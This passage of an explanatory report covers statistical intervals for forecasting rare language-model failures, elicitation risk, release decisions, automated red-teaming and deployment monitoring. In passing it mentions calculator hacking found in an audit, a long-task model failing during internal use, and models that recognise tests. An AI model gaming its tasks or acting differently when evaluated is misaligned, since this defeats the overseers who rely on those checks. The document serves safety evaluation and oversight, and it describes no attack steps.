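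At 99.99%, however, a correct bound would fail on only 1.4 days in the test period, on average. If failures were independent, a bound that fails twice as often as permitted would still fail at most once about 23% of the time. The test therefore provides much better evidence at moderate levels than at the highest one. Pasche and colleagues also left out data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift. A new model or jailbreak technique could change the errors just as abruptly, and a developer might not know in time to leave those data out.

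One way for a language model developer to apply the method is to treat each past behaviour as an observation, as in the example with 19 behaviours. Getting 50 errors in the top 5% would then take 1,000 past behaviours, each with its own large deployment set. The largest errors would also need to follow a smooth tail, and missing failure types could break this assumption by causing sudden jumps in the error.

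The other approach treats each evaluation query as an observation and its elicitation score as the error. If the underlying prediction is the same for every query, this method gives an upper confidence limit for a tail quantile, much like the intervals with an unknown tail shape described earlier, and it needs the same assumptions.

The result can also be very cautious. In the running example, it amounts to taking the worst case for both the tail scale and the deployment, which gives an upper end of 88%, compared with 68% for the exact prediction interval. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be overcautious and lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. They note that no method can give such a guarantee for a quantile beyond the data without further assumptions about the distribution. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*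 also describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and dependent on assumptions.

### Prediction intervals for benchmark scores

Researchers have tested prediction intervals for a different quantity, a language model's average score on a benchmark. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the results of 285 language models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. It predicts each score from the language model's size, the amount of training data, and the hidden skill levels of its family.

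To construct an interval, Cai and colleagues repeatedly draw plausible values for the statistical model's parameters and the family's skills, then draw a benchmark score from the resulting distribution. The middle 95% of the simulated scores is the prediction interval. It accounts for estimation error and the expected variation in the score.

The intervals were tested on about ten models, including Qwen-2-72B and Meta-Llama-3-70B. The statistical model was first fitted to data that included smaller models from the same families but excluded close relatives of each test model. For example, the data used to predict the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model left out the base model of that size and everything derived from it. A backtest of rare-failure forecasts could exclude close relatives in the same way.

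Cai and colleagues report that nearly all the intervals contained the observed score, but they do not give a coverage rate. Ten models and 12 benchmarks allow at most 120 comparisons, and some scores were missing. The comparisons are also related, because the test set includes several pairs of base and chat models and each model appears on many benchmarks. The test could reveal badly overconfident intervals, but it could not distinguish 95% coverage from 90% with much confidence.

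Even perfect coverage for benchmark scores would be little evidence of how well a method forecasts rare failures. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so a failure on one query in a million changes the expected score by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Two models can therefore have the same score and very different tails. The main source of uncertainty also differs. Cai and colleagues found that most of the width of their intervals came from variation in the scores that would remain even if the parameters were known. In the running example of a tail forecast, about three-quarters of the variance comes from estimating the tail scale. A method can therefore do well on benchmark scores without solving the main statistical problem in tail forecasting.

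The extrapolation is also much shorter. It covers a roughly tenfold increase in parameters, from 7 or 8 billion to about 70 billion, and the fitted data included models of similar size from other families.

### Extrapolating beyond the backtest

Jones and colleagues tested worst-query forecasts on simulated deployments 10 to 900 times as large as the evaluation sets. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million. Intervals with good coverage in the simulations may still have poor coverage at that scale, because errors too small to notice in the backtest can grow as the forecast extrapolates further.

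Suppose the true tail shape ξ in the running example is 0.05, but the developer assumes an exponential tail with the same threshold and tail scale. At 100,000 queries, the assumed tail quantile is too low by 0.27 on the score scale. The worst query's score varies between deployments by about as much (its standard deviation is 0.26), so a backtest with few independent behaviours could easily miss the error. At a billion queries, the error is 1.73, nearly seven times that standard deviation.

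Splitting a pool of queries also cannot reveal a type of failure that is absent from the pool. If one query in ten million always makes the model fail, 99% of pools of 100,000 queries will contain no such query, but a deployment of a billion queries will contain about a hundred.

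## Using intervals in deployment decisions

A release decision depends on whether a risk exceeds some limit. The argument for attaching intervals to forecasts of rare failures is that the forecasts can be wrong by orders of magnitude, and a single number doesn't show whether the true risk could be on the other side of the limit.

The argument works only if the developer has a numerical limit and knows which quantity the limit applies to. A large forecast error matters only if the forecast and the true risk could be on different sides of the limit. If a forecast of one in a billion were too low by a factor of a million, the risk would still be well under a limit of 10%. In the misuse tests of Jones and colleagues, the average error was a factor of about 50, so a point forecast within a factor of 50 of the limit is weak evidence of which side the risk is on.

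In the running example, ten of 1,000 evaluation queries exceeded the threshold by an average of 0.2, and the forecast for Q(100,000) was 7%. If the developer's rule were to release the model only when Q(100,000) is at most 10%, the forecast would meet that limit, but its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 44%. With the 1/σ prior, the probability that Q(100,000) exceeds 10% is about 42%, so the model is only slightly more likely to meet the limit than to exceed it.

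A limit on the worst query that users actually send is stricter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* forecasts the probability that the worst of n queries exceeds such a limit. In the running example, that probability would be 38% for a limit of 10% even if the developer knew that the tail scale was exactly 0.2. Including the uncertainty in the tail scale raises it to about 50%.

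### What more testing buys

Suppose the developer tests 10,000 queries instead, and 100 of them exceed the same threshold by the same average amount. The two-sided 95% interval for Q(100,000) narrows from 0.9%–55% to about 3.4%–14.4%. The one-sided upper bound falls from 44% to about 13%, which is still above the limit. The developer would need roughly 290 exceedances, or 29,000 queries, to bring the bound down to 10% if the average excess stayed at 0.2.

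The average excess would not stay exactly the same, so before running more tests the developer should ask how often those tests would lead to the right decision. The next table compares three hypothetical models with exponential tails and the same threshold for the top 1 in 100 queries. Their true values of Q(100,000) are 1%, 7% and 20%, so only the third should fail.

| Test for release | Queries | Passes if truth is 1% | Passes if truth is 7% | Passes if truth is 20% |
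|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast below 10% | 1,000 | 99% | 67% | 30% |
| Upper bound below 10% | 1,000 | 53% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Forecast below 10% | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% | 2% |
| Upper bound below 10% | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 25% | Under 0.1% |

With 1,000 queries, a decision based on the point forecast approves the dangerous model 30% of the time. Using the upper bound instead almost always blocks that model, but it also blocks the 7% model 92% of the time. Testing 10,000 queries removes nearly all the false alarms for the 1% model but leaves most of them for the 7% model. Approving the 7% model 80% of the time would take about 62,000 queries, more than half the number in the deployment. Further evaluation is therefore worthwhile when the true risk is probably far from the limit, but much less so when it is close.

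If the limit applies to the worst query in one deployment, more testing helps even less. With 100 exceedances averaging 0.2, the chance that the worst query exceeds 10% is still about 41%, and more testing can't bring it below 38% unless the estimated tail changes. To get that chance down to 5%, a developer needs a less dangerous model, with a Q(100,000) of about 1.5% if the tail scale stays the same.

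A larger evaluation may also reveal a new failure type and make the forecast less stable for a while. A type that makes up one query in 20,000 has a 39% chance of appearing among 10,000 queries. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that when the expected number of such queries is around one, the forecast can vary a lot, because each one that appears changes the fitted line. The line describes the rare type only when the evaluation contains many more of those queries than the fit uses. At a rate of one in 20,000, a fit to ten scores therefore needs an evaluation much larger than 200,000 queries. If the forecast jumps after more testing, the developer should look at the queries that caused the jump before fitting another line.

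### Setting the confidence level

The right confidence level depends on how bad it is to release a model that exceeds the limit (a missed failure) compared with holding back one that does not (a false alarm). There is no technical reason to use 95%. If a missed failure is L times as bad as a false alarm, releasing has the lower expected loss when the probability of exceeding the limit is below 1/(1 + L). A 95% upper bound therefore fits L = 19, and a 99% bound fits L = 99. In the running example, the 99% bound is 69%.

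The developer can also start from the probability and calculate how bad a missed failure could be, relative to a false alarm, for release to still make sense. With a 42% chance that Q(100,000) exceeds the limit, releasing makes sense only if a missed failure is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. With 100 exceedances, the chance falls to 17% and the ratio rises to about five. Few people would consider leaking instructions for a chemical weapon only five times as bad as delaying a product, so neither evaluation would justify release for that kind of failure.

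This rule treats tail quantiles of 11% and 90% as equally bad. If harm rises steadily with the risk, the developer should average the harm over all plausible values, which gives the upper end of the interval more weight.

The unequal consequences of underestimates and overestimates also matter when comparing forecasting methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a score called SPB loss, with a parameter that sets how heavily it penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. The score stays finite when a method estimates a probability of exactly zero, and it penalises errors of the same ratio about equally across several orders of magnitude. A developer could use it to choose a forecasting method, but would still need a separate rule for deciding whether to release the model.

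### Release, restrict, test or mitigate

If the upper bound is below the limit, the developer has a statistical case for release, provided the assumptions about the tail and the queries are believable. If even the lower bound is above the limit, more testing will probably confirm the problem, and the developer should change the model or its safeguards. The changed model then needs to be evaluated on new queries, because the old ones guided the fix and would make the model look better than it is.

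When the interval includes the limit, the choice is harder. Further testing makes sense if queries are inexpensive and the forecast is well below the limit. Otherwise, the developer can use the interval to cap the number of queries in the release. In the running example, the fitted line reaches 10% at about 207,000 queries, but using the 95% upper bound on the tail scale lowers the cap to about 6,300. An evaluation with 100 exceedances would raise it to about 62,000. The cap keeps the tail quantile within the limit but does not guarantee that every query stays below it.

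*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI combined several of these options. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole task histories, and then restored limited access. An interval computed from the original evaluations would not have accounted for those failures, so limiting the model's use helped more than a forecast could have.

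### Does an incomplete interval give false authority?

An interval that only accounts for sampling error could be worse than no interval. People know that a forecast of 7% is rough, but "at most 44%, with 95% confidence" seems to account for every source of error. A release committee could reasonably conclude that the bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, when a curved tail or a missing failure type could make that chance much higher.

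The usual reply is that developers should report the interval as conditional, and put the things it leaves out next to it. For the running example, such a report could have three parts:

- If the tail is exponential and the test queries match deployment, the forecast for Q(100,000) is 7%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 44%.
- With the same average excess, changing the tail shape from −0.2 to 0.2 moves the forecast from 1.3% to 38%, before allowing for sampling error.
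- Any failure type that makes up less than one query in 334 has more than a 5% chance of being absent from the evaluation, and neither of the other figures allows for it.

Williams and colleagues give a good example of the third kind of statement, although it concerns a post-release audit of about 700,000 conversation turns. They assumed that there were at most ten new types of misbehaviour and that the audit would find any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold rate, or 0.5% for each of the ten. A type must occur about 20 times on average to have a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or 0.00286%. It would be about one-seventh of that if a single occurrence were enough for detection and there were only one type.

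The audit found no new type of failure, but that conclusion assumes perfect recall. Williams and colleagues have only one case as evidence of the audit's sensitivity, calculator hacking, which was fairly common, and they call this evidence limited. They also advise reading their rate forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, and note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

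The reply works better when the upper bound is above the limit, as in the running example. Leaving out other sources of error then does little harm, because accounting for uncertainty about the tail shape would raise the bound further. The objection is strongest when the bound is below the limit. The interval then rules out one reason for holding the model back, but the developer still needs separate evidence about tail shape and missing failure types. People will also sometimes quote the number without its conditions, and no reporting format can fully prevent that.

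### Choosing between two red-teaming models

Jones and colleagues tested using their forecasts to decide how to spend a budget for automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for prompts that make another misbehave. The red-teamer tries to find the query with the highest elicitation probability and can generate queries with either Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is cheaper, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which writes better ones. The budget covers 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku queries, and each Sonnet query costs 10 to 100 times as much. The red-teamer tests 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, forecasts the worst-query risk for the number of queries the budget would buy from each, and chooses the model with the higher forecast.

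| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% |
| Always choosing the more often correct model | 54% |
| Forecast, all 223 settings | 63% |
| Forecast, true risks more than two orders of magnitude apart | 79% |

In one example, Sonnet's worst query was more dangerous than Haiku's for the same number of queries, and Sonnet's risk also grew faster. Haiku was still the better choice, as forecast, because the budget would buy ten times as many Haiku queries.

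The improvement from 54% to 63% is modest and less certain than a count of 223 settings suggests. There are at most 144 combinations of evaluation size, budget and price, so the settings must also vary something else, such as the substance. Many of them probably share queries and so aren't independent. Even if all 223 were independent, the 63% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

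The 79% applies to the cases where a mistake would matter most, and it is the only accuracy figure for red-teaming that Jones and colleagues give in Anthropic's plain-language account. But a red-teamer can't tell in advance which cases those are, because that depends on the true risks. An interval for the difference between the two forecasts would help. If it clearly excluded zero, the red-teamer could spend the whole budget on one model. Otherwise, they could split the budget or test more queries first.

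Such an interval would also need to correct for the method's upward bias, which grows with the length of the forecast. Haiku is the cheaper model, so the same budget buys more of its queries and its forecast always extends further. The method therefore probably favours Haiku a little too often.

### Forecasting during deployment

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. The developer would measure elicitation probabilities on incoming queries and use the highest one as a running indicator of how close the model is to producing the behaviour. The developer would use the fitted line to estimate how many more queries the model could handle before the risk became too high. The additional data from real users' queries would also let the developer check whether the line still fits further into the tail.

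Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than a long historical window. They tracked misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change between one model and the next. The pattern reversed for the categories that varied most, and changes to system prompts during deployment complicate the comparison.

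A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low on one occasion, but a developer who recalculates it every week is more likely to get at least one bound that is too low. With 20 independent calculations, that chance would be 64%. It grows more slowly when the data accumulate, because each calculation reuses earlier data. For example, a standard two-sided 5% test of an average has about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive if it is run ten times at even intervals as the data accumulate.

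The danger of checking an interval repeatedly depends on what the developer does with the results. Suppose a developer has restricted a model and will lift the restriction the first time the upper bound falls below the limit. Each additional check makes it more likely that the bound will fall below the limit by chance one week and the developer will lift the restriction too early.

Sequential bounds solve this by keeping the total chance of error across all looks at the stated level. The simplest method divides the 5% among the looks. With ten planned looks, each gets 0.5%, so the developer uses a 99.5% bound each time. In the running example, this raises the upper bound from 44% to 77%. If there is no fixed end date, the developer can allow 2.5% for the first look and then halve the allowance at each later look, which keeps the total to at most 5%. Other methods, called confidence sequences,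 produce bounds that hold at every look simultaneously and are often tighter over long periods.

None of these methods corrects for an incorrect tail shape. They also assume that the quantity being estimated stays the same. If traffic changes or the developer updates the model, old and new queries no longer come from the same distribution, and combining them could hide a recent increase in risk. Using only recent queries avoids this but leaves fewer exceedances and a wider interval. After a model update, the developer should restart the count.

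### What developers publish

A limited search of OpenAI's system cards and safety documents from 2026 found no forecast that both extrapolates to failures too rare to observe and gives an interval. The search did not cover other developers, who may publish such forecasts. OpenAI does publish forecasts of more common misbehaviour, which it makes by using the new model to replay past conversations.

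The most detailed example is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy. It also compared simulations of the new model and its predecessor using Fisher's exact test at the 10% level and found two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the model still met its "safety bar" for sexual content, but did not give a number for that bar.

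The test shows whether a failure rate changed between two models by more than chance would usually produce. It does not show whether the rate is within a release limit, since a rate can be too high without having changed. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories, so up to one in ten categories with no real change would appear significant. It also plotted a range that would contain about 90% of the differences between simulated and real rates if the simulation were perfect. That range helps to check the simulation on GPT-5.5, but it is not an interval for GPT-5.6's future failure rate. OpenAI also could not fairly check the forecasts from the previous system card against real traffic, because it had changed the simulation too much.

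Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in rates of disallowed content, compared with 7 of 13 for an evaluation built from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, their forecasts did no better, on the average score they had chosen in advance, than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The error bars on their rates show one standard error, calculated from the sample size, so they leave out errors in the simulation itself. Those errors caused most of the largest misses, including the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking.

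OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if 54,000 tasks had produced no flags, a rate of 1 in 18,000 could not be ruled out at 95% confidence. OpenAI adds in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

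Conditional intervals would fit naturally in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An interval could support one claim in such an argument, with the tail assumption and the query population listed as conditions that need their own evidence.

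In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They recommend blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests, and alerts that can automatically pause a run.

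By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also introduced safety cases and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. A forecast with an upper bound could inform that judgement, but only if the reviewers first decide the maximum risk they will accept.
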